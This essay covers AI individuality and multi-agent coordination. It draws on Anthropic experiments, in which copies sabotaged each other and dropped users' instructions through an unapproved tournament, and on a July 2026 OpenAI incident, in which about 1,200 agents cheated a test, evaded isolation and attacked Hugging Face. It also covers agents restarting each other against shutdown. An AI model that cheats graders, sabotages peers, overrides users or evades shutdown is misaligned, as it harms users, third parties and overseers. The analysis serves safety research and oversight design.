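Botanists count such plants in two ways, as Clarke (2012) explains in *Plant individuality*. A genet is everything that has grown from one fertilised egg, so Pando is one genet. A ramet is a single physical plant, such as one trunk with its branches, so Pando has 47,000 ramets. Botanists who count genets regard a new trunk as growth, like a new branch on an oak, while those who count ramets regard it as a birth.

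Biologists' predictions depend on whether they count genets (whole clones) or ramets (individual plants). All the plants of the water weed *Hydrilla verticillata* in Florida are female, so they can't produce seeds, but they spread from tubers and buds and choke waterways across the state. The weed is a great success if biologists count ramets, but it has no offspring and is an evolutionary dead end if they count genets. Defenders of the genet count reply that the weed will lose out in the long run, because without sex it can't adapt quickly when conditions change. Clarke concludes that individuality comes in degrees and can exist at several levels at once.

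A third approach, which Yilmaz and Dupré take in a paper also called *Plant Individuality*, identifies individuals by the physiological processes that coordinate a plant's parts, such as hormone systems. This can give a different answer from either count. According to *A somatic genetic clock for clonal species*, ramets often become independent of each other after a few years, when the tissue between them breaks. A separated trunk still belongs to the genet, but nothing coordinates it with the rest.

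Copies of an AI model can be counted in all three ways, and here too the right count depends on the question. If five reviewers each overlook one security flaw in ten and their blind spots are unrelated, all five will miss the same flaw only once in 100,000 cases. Five copies of a model that overlook the same flaws will still miss one in ten. The copies should therefore count as roughly one reviewer when estimating how often the group will fail, but as five when tracking which of them has read a particular file.

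### What the copies share

In *The Pando Problem* (2025), Jan Kulveit argues that individuality in AI systems is often more like that of plants than that of people. He notes that "an AI" could refer to one conversation, one set of weights, a family of models that keeps its name and manner through successive updates, a character, or all of today's similar AI systems. The same weights can produce different characters, such as a polite assistant or a sneaky one, and developers could probably train a different model to play the same character. *How to Count AIs*, an article on legal liability, adds that what looks like a single AI agent is often an ensemble of instances running on several models. A single agent may therefore run on more than one set of weights.

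Kulveit warns that people who think of an AI system as a person may make opposite mistakes, both expecting it to be more stable and consistent than it is and overlooking cooperation between systems that are alike. He suggests holding a toothpick in each hand and making the hands fence. A real fight is hard to get because whatever controls one hand knows too much about what the other will do. Safety schemes that set AI systems against each other could fail for the same reason if the two sides aren't really separate.

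Whether copies are separate agents depends partly on what they share besides weights. *Different senses in which two AIs can be “the same”* distinguishes shared weights from shared context, shared memory, shared reward during training and a shared role in training. Two instances can share some of these and not others. Instances with the same weights can have different goals and different beliefs about their surroundings if they are given different tasks and files, because goals and beliefs also depend on an instance's instructions and history.

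Anthropic gave four copies of a model different information and had them choose as a group between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts that all four knew favoured the worse option, while facts that only single members knew favoured the better one. A lone agent with all the facts chose correctly almost every time. Groups of agents running on Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's strongest models, chose correctly in about 85% of 400 trials, and groups of the other models in only 17% to 36%. Anthropic notes that human groups make the same mistake, because people discuss what everyone already knows. The groups' trouble pooling what they knew is evidence that shared weights are not enough to make four instances one agent.

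### Acting alike and acting together

When it starts to rain, people in a park put up their umbrellas at about the same time. The rain is a common cause, and each person would do the same alone. The members of a rowing crew also move at the same time, but they adjust to each other to reach a shared goal. Anthropic's experiments, published in August 2026, include cases that look like each of these.

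| Task | Instructions | Means of coordinating | What the agents did |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Build a game | The same for all | Shared code project | 18 of 30 gave their branch the same name |
| Get jobs through a limited system | To manage job queues | None | Sent 2.4 million requests in one run, of which the system accepted 117 |
| Find security flaws | The same for all | Forum | Specialised and reviewed each other's findings |
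| Sell goods | Each to maximise its own profit | Private channel, or only public listings | Kept prices up |
| Rewrite a program | Incompatible | Only the machine they were all changing | Sabotaged each other, and often made a truce |

The 30 agents came online at the same moment, and 18 of them created a branch (a separate line of work in a code project) called "mvp-game-loop". A group that was working together would have avoided this, since agents doing separate work need separate branch names. An experimenter could check for a common cause by running a single agent many times with the same prompt. If it picked that name 60% of the time, 30 agents acting independently would pick it 18 times on average, and usually between 13 and 23 times. The collective bias in the naming games was different because it appeared only after agents had played each other.

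Agents that can talk to each other can still behave alike. When Anthropic asked a group of agents to work together and each create something impressive, over half chose to write either a program that draws images by tracing rays of light or a compiler that can compile itself. Although they could have compared plans, agents with similar projects ran into similar failures.

The flooded job queue also looks like the result of a common cause, since every agent came up with the same method. Because the agents were alike, the result was probably worse than it would have been with a mix of patient and impatient agents.

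Kulveit suggests that similar systems could cooperate without exchanging messages. If one system expects another built like it to take a certain action, it can treat this as evidence about what it will do itself, and the other can reason the same way. The prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by betraying the other, illustrates this. Suppose each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 and the other gets 0. If p is the probability that a copy makes the same choice, cooperating brings 3p points on average and defecting brings p + 5(1 − p), so cooperating is better when p is above 5/7, or about 71%. Many decision theorists reject this reasoning because a player's choice does not cause the copy's choice, and defecting gains more whatever the copy does.

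Anthropic's agents played a repeated version of this game and could talk to each other. They all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards. Their choices matched as closely as Kulveit's argument requires, so copies can be highly predictable to each other and still fail to use this to achieve a common goal.

The search for security flaws is a better example of agents acting together. If a common cause explained all their behaviour, agents with the same prompt should have looked for the same flaws. Instead they specialised, so they were evidently responding to each other, even if they only shared an aim.

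The pricing game is harder to classify. The sellers clearly coordinated when they had a private channel, and one argued in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". Without the channel, their matching prices may have had a common cause, because they all had the same costs and could have reached the same price by the same reasoning. An experimenter could test this by changing one seller's listed price without telling the others why. If the others followed, they would be responding to the listings, and if they didn't, a common cause would be more likely. But following would show only that each seller watched its competitors, as shopkeepers do when they match a rival's discount.

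In a longer version of the game-building project, only some models were good at working closely together. Groups of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a fantasy game, with a forum and a shared code project. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 agents, which ran on the oldest models in the test, worked on the same files and got in each other's way. In the groups of 80, they proposed 876 and 980 changes respectively, but few were completed and added to the game. The newer Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents had most of their changes accepted, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents did a lot of work on shared files and still had most of it accepted. Appointing one agent as chief executive or prescribing which teams to form made little difference, and all the games were bad.

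### Three copies with incompatible tasks

In another experiment, Anthropic asked three copies of one model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language. All three could change the machine the program ran on, and none knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times for each model, and each run lasted up to four hours.

Copies of every model soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They shut down each other's programs, blocked each other's access to the machine and disguised their own software. Some runs ended when one copy locked the others out, and some when all but one gave up. In others, the copies agreed on a truce, often after apologising, removing the harmful software and asking for a human to step in.

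How the conflict ended depended heavily on the model. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs ended by force or were still going when time ran out. With Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models, most were settled within two hours. Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its runs, the highest share, followed by Sonnet 5. In some Mythos runs, though, one copy first won by force, then gave back what it had taken and made a truce. Anthropic concludes that more capable models are not necessarily better at coordinating and can use force sooner.

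These runs are strong evidence that shared weights are not enough to make one agent. A person with conflicting wishes can weigh them against each other in one mind, but each of the three copies had to guess what the others wanted by looking at what happened to the machine. The two hands in Kulveit's example can't have a real fight because one brain controls both. Nothing controlled all three copies, so they could fight.

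Clarke argues in *Plant Individuality and Multilevel Selection Theory* that an individual can have competition among its parts, and that in many plants this competition can benefit the whole. Three copies that sabotage each other could likewise be one individual in the sense that the aspen clone Pando is. But a plant doesn't need aims to be one individual in this sense, so this gives no reason to call the copies one agent. The fighting also benefited no one, and it kept all three copies from finishing their work while it lasted.

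The copies' instructions determined what they fought for, since each pursued the language in its own prompt, but their shared weights affected how they fought and how they stopped. The instructions were the same for every model, so the difference between Mythos 5's truces and Opus 4.6's unfinished battles must come from the models themselves. The shared weights also made the three copies in each run alike in how quickly they became suspicious, how far they escalated and how willing they were to talk, even though they worked for opposite ends.

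The runs also don't show how copies would treat each other if they knew they were copies, because an agent that attacks an unknown intruder has not decided whether to treat another instance of itself as an enemy. Anthropic could tell half of the groups that all three agents run on the same model. It could also run groups of three equally capable models from different developers. If copies made peace no sooner than the mixed groups did, shared weights would not help agents cooperate when their tasks conflict. If copies made peace sooner, that might be because a copy can work out what another is doing by asking itself what it would do with a different instruction. Anthropic thinks Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, which repeatedly failed to consider the others' goals, lacked something like this.

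In several Mythos 5 runs, the copies went further than a truce and held a tournament. They agreed to compare how well the program performed in each language, and the losers abandoned their users' instructions and left the program to the winner. The copy working in Rust, a language known for speed, had looked for a measure that the others would accept as neutral but that Rust would probably win. Its own aim therefore shaped the rule, but all three copies followed the rule once they had accepted it. In Pettit's terms, the copies were closer to the human chain on the beach than to a company, because they had a way to settle one dispute but no standing procedure for settling others. This is still the clearest case in these experiments of copies putting a collective decision above their own tasks. An operator may prefer a tournament to sabotage, but two of the three users did not get what they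 had asked for, and no person had approved the method.

### Agents that call themselves a swarm

If shared weights don't make copies one agent, the way they think of themselves might. In *The Artificial Self*, Douglas and colleagues gave a model a description of what it is, such as its weights or a stable character, and asked how much it would like to switch to other descriptions. Models strongly disliked a description that contradicted itself. Douglas and colleagues also found that people's assumptions about a model can influence how it describes itself, and that how a model identifies can affect what it does.

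A follow-up study, *incoherent ai identities can also be stable*, put the same kind of question to five models in 4,200 trials. The descriptions identified the model with its weights, one conversation, all its running instances together, its character, its line of successive versions, or its continuing pattern of commitments and relationships. Each description also had a version with contradictions added. On average, the models rated the description of themselves as all their running instances below even the contradictory version of the character description. In one trial, Claude Opus 4.6 objected that it had no access to other instances, no shared experience with them and no coordination.

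Those objections would be weaker for agents that share a message board. The study also found that models tend to keep whatever description they start with. In 36 of 48 comparisons, models that had been given a contradictory description still gave it the highest average rating. This was mostly because of GPT-4o and Grok 4.3, which almost always favoured the description they had been given. Stronger models did this less. So a model may not choose to see itself as part of a collective, but it might accept the idea if the text in its context describes it that way.

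Some of the OpenAI agents in the July 2026 incident called their group a swarm, and some observers have suggested that the word may have affected their behaviour. An agent that reads messages addressed to "the swarm" may infer that it is a member and write similar messages, which the next agent reads. Agents that think of themselves this way might put the group's success above their own tasks, or copy the destructive behaviour that people associate with swarms of locusts. The evidence for this is indirect, since it comes from asking models to rate descriptions of themselves rather than from watching them give up their tasks for others. The agents may also have used "swarm" only as a convenient word for a large number of agents.

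A rival explanation is that the agents trade favours. Training mostly rewards an agent for completing its own task, so it may help others because they might later help with that task. A busy message board would then be more like a market than a colony. A simpler possibility is that the agents help anyone who asks because developers train models to be helpful. In that case, helping would be another example of agents acting alike from a common cause.

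Three experiments could separate these explanations. The first would replace "swarm" with "other agents" in every message and leave the rest unchanged. If agents then helped each other less, the word had caused some of the help, because the change shouldn't affect agents that trade favours or are generally helpful. The second would have agents ask for help shortly before they shut down, when everyone knows they can't return a favour. Agents that only trade favours should refuse, while generally helpful agents should agree. Agents that identify with the swarm should help an agent that is about to shut down if its work is useful to the others. The third would bring in a stranger from outside the group who offers nothing in return. Generally helpful agents should treat the stranger like anyone else, but agents that identify with the swarm should favour its members.

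More than one explanation could be true. Agents might trade favours first and talk about a swarm later, as people who trade regularly may begin to think of themselves as a community. An experimenter would therefore need to repeat the tests as the messages built up, and include a group of agents that never saw the word "swarm".

Even if the word did change how agents behave, each agent might only have acquired the aim of helping the swarm. The agents would then share an aim, much as patriotic citizens do even when they disagree about what their country needs. To test whether the swarm has a goal of its own, an experimenter could give the agents conflicting information about what would help it most. If each agent kept doing what it thought best, the agents would share an aim but the swarm would have no goal. If they settled on one course, held the doubters to it and revised it together when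 it failed, the case for a group goal would be much stronger. The Mythos 5 tournaments suggest that copies can settle on one course without thinking of themselves as a swarm.

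## The 1,200 OpenAI agents that organised themselves in July 2026

In the second week of July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test. Each had its own task and computing budget and was supposed to work alone. About 1,200 of them, which called themselves a swarm, found a way to contact each other and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files over the next five days. They cheated on the test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mostly hoping to learn how the test was graded. About 95% of the 1,200 ran on an unreleased OpenAI research model, and the rest ran on another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

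### How the agents worked together

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of the safety organisation Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing what happened. They say the main message board began on the evening of July 8, when an agent with an impossible task posted a request for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

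The next morning, a second agent with the same task and a much larger budget introduced itself. The founder sent over its notes, and the second agent became the board's main coordinator. It reasoned that it should find a way to delegate and "not own everything", then sent hundreds of assignments. It sent roughly 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. Its share started at about 20% and fell to about 5% as other coordinators emerged. Agents often passed on parts of the work it gave them. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, 9 had at some point received work that traced back to it.

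The agents also made rules. An agent posted HOLD to ask others to wait and VETO to block a proposal, and the "owner" of a piece of work was the agent in charge of it. When the list of messages became too long to read easily, one agent set up a mailbox for replies to itself, and others did the same. After an agent accidentally posted under another's name, some agents began signing their messages with cryptographic keys. Nineteen agents had posted keys and sent 429 signed messages by the end of July 13.

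The attack on Hugging Face grew out of one of the board's projects. Early on July 11, about 20% of the agents on the board were taking part. After one of them reported a breakthrough, hundreds dropped other work to join. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% joined, though some may have taken part only briefly. About 700 agents joined in all.

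### How far to trust the record

The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, many of them millions of words long, so they relied on AI agents to read most of them. These readers ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, as did some of the agents under investigation. The readers made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and they often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. Wijk and colleagues warn that this may have made the agents they studied look more impressive and better coordinated than they were. They also could not rule out that the readers had misled them on purpose.

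The counts of agents and messages are more reliable than the claims about motives. The investigators traced a random sample of 100 messages and found the likely sender of 99 of them among their transcripts, so they probably saw most of what happened on the board. But they had no time to check the classification of agents' reasons in detail, and OpenAI limited how much of the agents' reasoning the investigators could quote. They also found it hard to tell how much of the coordination helped the agents and how much distracted them. By July 13, the agents had not found the general method of cheating they were looking for.

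### By-product or gold rush?

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the agents' actions as "a byproduct" of their attempts to solve the test. Strictly speaking, that word better fits what happened on July 4, when earlier agents used a shared server so heavily that it failed. The failure helped none of them, and there is no sign that they intended it. By contrast, hundreds of agents worked deliberately on the attack on Hugging Face.

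A sceptic would reply that they could all have done so for their own purposes. The investigators had an AI model classify the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons, and these were among the most common:

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
| --- | --- |
| To learn about the grader or get access to it | 97 |
| To find a solution to its task, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
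| To get passwords or computers that could be useful to many agents | 66 |
| To see what it could find | 44 |
| Because another agent assigned it the work, or as its part in a division of labour | 25 |
| To help its peers or the collective, or to return a favour | 21 |

Almost all of these agents had a reason connected with passing the test, and only about a fifth mentioned helping others. This looks like a gold rush, in which hundreds of prospectors hear of one find and go to the same valley. They all go there on purpose, but the crowd has no goal beyond those of its members.

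The agents freely shared discoveries that did nothing for their own tasks, though. Wijk and colleagues noticed no free-riding, such as agents getting others to do the general work while they concentrated on their own tasks, and found only a few explicit exchanges of favours. The sceptic therefore has to add that many agents also wanted to help their peers. With that addition, the members' own aims may still be enough to explain what the group did.

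### What OpenAI trained the model to do

On the selection view, the answer depends on how the agents came to be helpful. OpenAI trained the research model "to advance persistence and multiagent collaboration", among other abilities. In some training tasks, a model could hand parts of its work to a few other agents and talk to them through an official tool. OpenAI later found rare cases in which agents without the tool improvised ways to communicate and training then reinforced this. In one training run that contributed to the research model, the more serious kinds of unauthorised contact became more common over time. OpenAI's explanation, in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), is that agents carried over a habit from tasks where working together was allowed and useful.

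This would be selection on groups only if agents that worked together shared a score, and OpenAI does not say whether they did. Separate scores would have rewarded asking for help but not giving it. Even with shared scores, the selection would have acted on small teams with a common task, but the agents in July had hundreds of different tasks.

The agents' habit of leaving each other messages persisted. On May 12, an agent in training left a note asking others for a missing file, and within a day other agents were finding such notes and adding their own. In early July, OpenAI rebuilt the server that held the messages, which erased them. By July 8, agents had a new board that worked differently. That looks like both marks of a goal, because the board came back after a disturbance and by a different route.

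A common cause explains the board's return better than an attempt to restore it. Copies of a model that had learned to look for help kept getting tasks they could not do alone. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The new board's founder was not restoring an earlier one, and did not know about a smaller board that other agents had started five hours before. It later concluded that many agents had discovered messaging at the same time.

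### A mistake that kept itself going

The board outlasted many of the agents that used it and influenced what new agents did. Agents nearing the end of their budgets left their notes there, and others saved copies of their work. After July 13, a later set of agents found the board and adopted the practice of signing messages.

However, OpenAI launched the new agents on July 10 and 11; the population did not produce them. In this respect the population was like the lawn that a gardener reseeds, rather than the online shop whose agents start their own replacements. The population also used up some of its members in risky experiments and could not replace them.

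A mistaken belief sustained itself better than the population did. Agents thought the grader would disqualify any agent that had come across its answer in a forbidden way, and they called such agents "poisoned". OpenAI's grader did not check for this, but agents warned newcomers about it, the newcomers repeated the warning, and for days hundreds of agents worked on ways around the nonexistent rule. The belief resembles the online shop's mistaken note about its test server.

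### Holds, vetoes and precedents

On List and Pettit's theory, the same mistake is slight evidence of group agency, because only something that represents its surroundings can be wrong about them. Agents that had never tested the belief about the grader adopted it from the board and acted on it.

One small team also came close to having settled ways of deciding what to do. Its members had agreed that only one member, B, would write to a shared store. A file that B looked after then disappeared from the store, and B did not answer messages. Another member, D, had a copy and wondered whether breaking the rule would be worse than leaving the file missing. It remembered that a third member had once waited for a set time in an emergency before acting. So D announced a countdown and restored the file when no veto came. B later returned and thanked it. The team had used its own past practice to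 settle a case that its rule did not cover, which is the kind of thing Pettit means by a plan for making plans.

In another case, an agent wanted to email the owner of a private dataset to request access, and asked the board for consent or a veto. A second agent objected that this would mean manipulating a real person, and the first dropped the idea, apparently accepting a single objection as a veto.

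However, not all the agents followed these rules. One agent announced a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it, and went ahead when nobody replied. Some agents ignored requests to pause and interfered with others' work. Agents could also easily claim authority. OpenAI describes an agent that paused because it thought its next action was unauthorised. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took this as permission. It dropped a sound judgement because another agent told it to hurry, whereas Pettit's groups reconsider their judgements when those judgements conflict.

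The agents seem to have used their messages more to converse than to coordinate. In the investigators' rough classification of about 70,000 messages, 53% shared information or replied to someone, 27% asked for something, and 5% dealt with coordination, such as claiming a job or calling a halt. Small teams like D's are more plausibly group agents than the 1,200 agents together.

The population was also probably not one agent directing the rest, which is Pettit's worry about groups with a single spokesperson. The main coordinator sent only a tenth of the assignments and was not among the leaders of the attack. In an accident at about half past one in the morning on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped running, including the attack's most important coordinators, and activity on the board fell sharply. Nobody can tell how much of the fall came from losing these leaders, because many ordinary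 members stopped at the same moment, for reasons the investigators could not establish, and the attack had turned up little about the grader. By July 13 the remaining agents had a new coordinator and had returned to an earlier project.

### Agents that risked their own tasks

Some agents ran experiments that could end their run or ruin their task, even though the results would be useful only to other agents. These sacrifices are the best evidence that the agents were not just pursuing their own tasks side by side. One agent agreed to try something that might crash it permanently and promised to report back, but it sent no further messages. Within ten minutes, other agents were telling everyone not to repeat the test.

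The main coordinator often appointed a long-running agent as a recruiter to find volunteers with little budget left. Recruiters also pressured agents that believed they were poisoned. One such agent promised to take part in an experiment, reasoning that "We should obey collective", and then tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent told the volunteer that it had no score left to lose, that the result would save hundreds, and that it should keep its word. The volunteer wrote that its gut was against throwing away its remaining budget, but decided that fairness required it to go ahead. The investigators could not confirm that it went ahead.

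Another agent still had a very large budget and worried about wasting its chance. It agreed after concluding that its prospects were "already near zero". The agents' belief about the grader was false, so some volunteers may have given up more than they realised. But their motives depend on what they thought they were giving up, which was often very little.

When its own turn came, the agent that had proposed one series of these experiments removed its experiment minutes before submitting its work. It was over 90% confident that it already had what it needed to pass, and it put the risk that the experiment would spoil this at more than 10%.

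Suppose, using invented numbers, that an experiment has a one in ten chance of producing a discovery that raises 200 other agents' chances of passing by five percentage points each. On average, the experiment leads to one extra pass among those agents (0.1 × 200 × 0.05), while the agent that volunteers to run it is certain to fail.

| Volunteer's chance of passing without the experiment | Agent that cares only about its own task | Agent that gives each other task a twentieth of the weight of its own | One agent in charge of everyone, counting all tasks equally |
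| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | Has no reason either way | Goes ahead | Goes ahead |
| 2% | Refuses | Goes ahead | Goes ahead |
| 60% | Refuses | Refuses | Goes ahead if it has no cheaper volunteer |

For the agent that cares a little about others, the extra pass is worth 0.05 of a pass of its own. That is more than the 0.02 it gives up in the second row, but much less than the 0.6 in the third. The known volunteers mostly belong in the first two rows. Pure self-interest can't explain at least some of their choices, but mild helpfulness explains them as well as a group goal does. Recruiters' preference for volunteers with little to lose fits both explanations, because the group loses least by using such agents and they are also the easiest to persuade.

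Even an agent that gave up a good chance of passing might care about the others as much as about itself. People donate kidneys to strangers without belonging to a group agent. An agent that disagreed with an experiment but took part because the group had decided on it would be better evidence that the group had a goal of its own. The volunteer that asked for a delay comes closest, since it was reluctant and gave way. But it had made a promise and may have been keeping it, which people also do without forming a group agent.

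### One agent or 1,200?

On the predictive view, a population has goals of its own if an observer can predict its behaviour better by treating it as a single agent. Suppose she assumed that this population wanted as many of its members as possible to pass the test. She would correctly expect the agents to share discoveries, divide up the work and use the volunteers the population could most easily spare, but she would fail to predict that they also blocked each other's work, duplicated it so often that the coordinator complained, and ignored each other's requests to stop.

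If she instead assumed 1,200 helpful agents, each somewhat more concerned with its own task than with anyone else's, she would expect them to share, to volunteer when it took little effort, and to quarrel. That seems the better model of the population, although the single-agent model may work well for some small teams. But both models were fitted after the fact, and either is easy to adjust to match what is already known. The accident on July 12 came closest to an intervention that could have tested them, but it stopped too many kinds of agent at once.

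### A collective, a tribe or a security failure?

The press tended to treat the population as one organisation. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reported that the agents formed a "sprawling hierarchy" and "sacrificed their own". OpenAI itself calls the attack the first known case of an "automated agent collective" acting offensively without authorisation. The chains of assignments show some hierarchy, but it was loose and agents could leave it. OpenAI quotes some agents that looked at the board, judged the attack unethical and declined to take part.

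The psychologist Morris (2026) argues in *I study tribal psychology and build AI agents for my business students* that the OpenAI agents should be called a tribe, not a swarm. Members of a swarm react to their neighbours, as starlings do in a flock, while members of a tribe share knowledge and customs. Morris thinks humans first learned to imitate their peers, then to emulate respected members and make sacrifices for the group, and finally to preserve the ways of the past. He thinks the agents went through the same steps in days.

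The spread of mailboxes supports Morris, since at least one agent saw another's mailbox and deliberately copied it. D's use of precedent supports him too. His sequence, in which continuity comes last, is less convincing, because the founder handed its notes to a successor on the board's first morning, at about the time of the first risky experiments. Morris also writes that agents introduced signatures because impersonators were faking messages, but the one case that Wijk and colleagues describe was an accident. And a tribe need not have a goal of its own, since people can share a language, customs and respected elders while each family looks after its own interests.

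Others see the episode as an ordinary security failure that has been described too dramatically. According to an AI-assisted issue of the newsletter Contraptions, the security engineer Heidy Khlaaf argues that OpenAI ran very persistent agents with weakened safeguards in a badly isolated system, and that talk of agents going "rogue" obscures this. The issue also reports that the neuroscientist Anil Seth objected to descriptions of the agents as excited or frustrated. OpenAI's account supports much of Khlaaf's criticism, since it says an internal team had noticed both the messages and the forbidden internet access in late May.

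Poor security explains how the agents reached each other and Hugging Face, but not why they answered strangers' questions, invented a veto or volunteered for experiments. *Contraptions* suggests keeping three claims apart. The agents clearly made plans of their own, and to some extent they organised themselves, but nobody has shown that they invented a new ultimate goal. This seems right, and it means several of the readings can be true together. Weak isolation gave the agents the opportunity to cooperate, training for teamwork gave them the habit, and impossible tasks gave many of them the same aim. The reading that they formed a new collective agent is the only one that requires more than this, and it has the weakest evidence.

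### What would decide between the readings

*Contraptions* proposes a test of the security reading. Researchers would fix the security faults, give a large population of agents hard individual tasks and a safe shared message board, and see whether they organise themselves again. If they do, "bad security explained the escape but not the swarm". To test the role of training, OpenAI could repeat the experiment with a version of the model not trained in teamwork. If that version left the board mostly empty, or used it only to ask for help, the trained habit of teamwork would be the main cause.

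Other experiments could separate a shared aim from a habit of helping, and both from a goal of the whole:

| What the experimenter does | If agents mainly want to pass their own tests | If agents have a habit of helping | If the population has a goal of its own |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tells some agents halfway through that they have already passed | They stop working for the others | They help whoever asks | The others give them the risky experiments, since they can no longer lose |
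| Asks for help with something unrelated to the common project | They refuse | They agree | They refuse, or agree only when the project can spare them |
| Stops the coordinators and nobody else | Agents return to their own tasks | Agents go on helping each other, but the large projects fade | Other agents take over the coordinators' work and finish the same projects |

The last experiment would repeat the July 12 accident without stopping ordinary members. For comparison, the experimenter should stop the same number of randomly chosen agents in another population. Only OpenAI could run these tests on the research model itself, which it has deactivated and locked away.

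The existing transcripts could show why agents agreed to the sacrifices. Investigators could list every agent that a recruiter approached, note how likely each thought it was to pass, and compare those that agreed with those that refused. If agents agreed only when they thought they had little to lose, mild helpfulness would explain the sacrifices. If agents with good prospects agreed nearly as often as those with poor ones, investigators could read their reasoning to see whether they cared enough about their peers to accept the loss, or thought the experiment was a bad idea but went along because the group had decided on it.

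## What to test, monitor and correct when agents act together

In early July 2026, OpenAI rebuilt the server where its agents had been leaving each other messages and closed the security hole they had used. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company then resumed training, thinking it had fixed the problem. The agents soon found another way to leave messages, because the repair had not changed their reasons for doing so.

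To correct a group of agents, an operator needs to know what sustains the unwanted pattern. If the pattern is a by-product, she can change the members or their conditions, and nothing in the group will act to restore it. If the group has a goal, she should expect its members to find another way to pursue it. She then has to change whatever sustains the goal, which could be the members' shared record, the agent that coordinates them or the reward used to train them. OpenAI's agents did find another way, but probably because each copy had the same habit. In such a case, the aim comes from training, so deleting the record or stopping the coordinator achieves little.

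### One pattern, two diagnoses

Suppose a shop uses 60 agents to deal with 1,000 complaints a week. The agents share a file of notes, and one of them coordinates the rest. The manager discovers that 320 customers a week are still waiting for help although an agent has marked their complaint as settled. In most of these cases, the agent closed the complaint because the customer had not replied within a day.

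This could be a by-product of the one-day limit, which someone may have put in every agent's instructions to keep the list short, without thinking of customers who rarely check their email. Or perhaps the developer trained the agents together and rewarded them all for the share of complaints closed within three days. The coordinator now watches that share, and when it falls, the agents look for new ways to raise it. The manager extends the limit to a week and counts again a month later.

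| Customers left waiting each week | Before the change | After, if the pattern is a by-product | After, if the group has a goal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent closed the complaint too early | 300 | 30 | 30 |
| Agent relabelled the complaint as an enquiry | 10 | 10 | 200 |
| Agent told the customer to start a new complaint | 10 | 10 | 90 |
| Total | 320 | 50 | 320 |

Early closures fall by 90% in both cases, so a manager who counts only those will think she has succeeded. If the group has a goal, as many customers are waiting as before, and they are harder to find. She would notice this by asking a sample of customers whether anyone had helped them, because that measures the harm itself rather than one way of causing it.

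If the total has gone back up, she should reward the agents only for complaints that customers confirm as settled, and remove the workarounds from the shared notes. Replacing the coordinator is not enough, because a new one trained on the old reward would probably rediscover the workarounds. Changing the reward should also work if the group has no goal of its own and each agent wants a high closure rate for itself.

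The opposite mistake also does harm. Suppose the pattern is a by-product, but the manager decides that the group is working against her. She replaces the coordinator, deletes the notes and retrains the agents, which takes six weeks. Meanwhile, the one-day limit stays in the instructions and almost 2,000 more customers are left waiting. She has also lost whatever the notes recorded about faulty products.

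She can work out which remedy to try first. If changing the limit and watching the result takes two weeks, retraining takes six, and p is the probability that the group has a goal, then starting with the limit takes 2 + 6p weeks on average and starting with retraining takes 6 + 2(1 − p). The limit is the better first step unless p is above 75%. This assumes that the harm is bearable in the meantime. If agents are breaking into another company's servers, their operator should stop all of them before looking for the cause.

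Incomplete corrections may also do lasting harm. Will Anderson of the Cooperative AI Foundation argues in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that any process that removes misbehaving groups will favour those with the most persistent goals, since they survive. But selection only works if something passes from one group to the next. The founder of OpenAI's second board knew nothing about the first, so erasing the first probably selected for very little. The danger is greater when some of the record survives, or when the next model trains on what the surviving groups did.

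### Why safe members need not make a safe group

Developers mostly test agents one at a time. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives three reasons why this is not enough. Agents that serve their owners faithfully can still conflict if the owners want incompatible things. Errors that are harmless in one agent can build up when other agents rely on its work. And a group can develop dangerous abilities or goals that no member has.

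In a simple case, one office agent can read customers' private files but can't send anything outside the company, and another can send emails but can't open the files. Each passes a test for leaking private data, because a leak requires both abilities. Then the company gives them a shared notebook. The first agent writes a summary of a customer's case in it, and the second copies the summary into an email to a supplier. Private data has left the company, although both agents stayed within their permissions.

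The same can happen with corrigibility, an agent's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off. Anderson cites work by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond showing that individually corrigible agents can form a group that is not corrigible. For example, two agents might each stop when told to, but also restart the other if it stops. An operator who stops them one at a time will always have one running, and testing either agent alone would not reveal the problem.

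An operator cannot simply multiply the members' success rates to estimate a group's reliability. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) notes that existing techniques for constraining agents cover a single step or agent and do not certify a whole pipeline, and that agents built on the same model may fail together. The effect of shared failures depends on how the agents are arranged. If a job has ten steps and each works 99% of the time, the whole job succeeds about 90% of the time when failures are unrelated and 99% when all the steps fail on the same cases, so shared failures help. But a second checker adds little if it misses the same errors as the first. Similarity is therefore most dangerous where one agent is supposed to catch another's mistakes, and Anderson recommends monitors from a different family of models.

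The July incident is weaker evidence for this argument than it may seem, because the agents involved were not safe to begin with. As Anderson notes, agents were unlikely to find the message board unless they were already looking for a way to cheat. OpenAI later found that the model's tendency to break into infrastructure during the test could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the software and instructions that ChatGPT's customers get. Anderson also mentions a more direct comparison by Shen and colleagues, who found that organisations of AI agents often behaved less ethically than the same model did alone.

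### Testing whole populations

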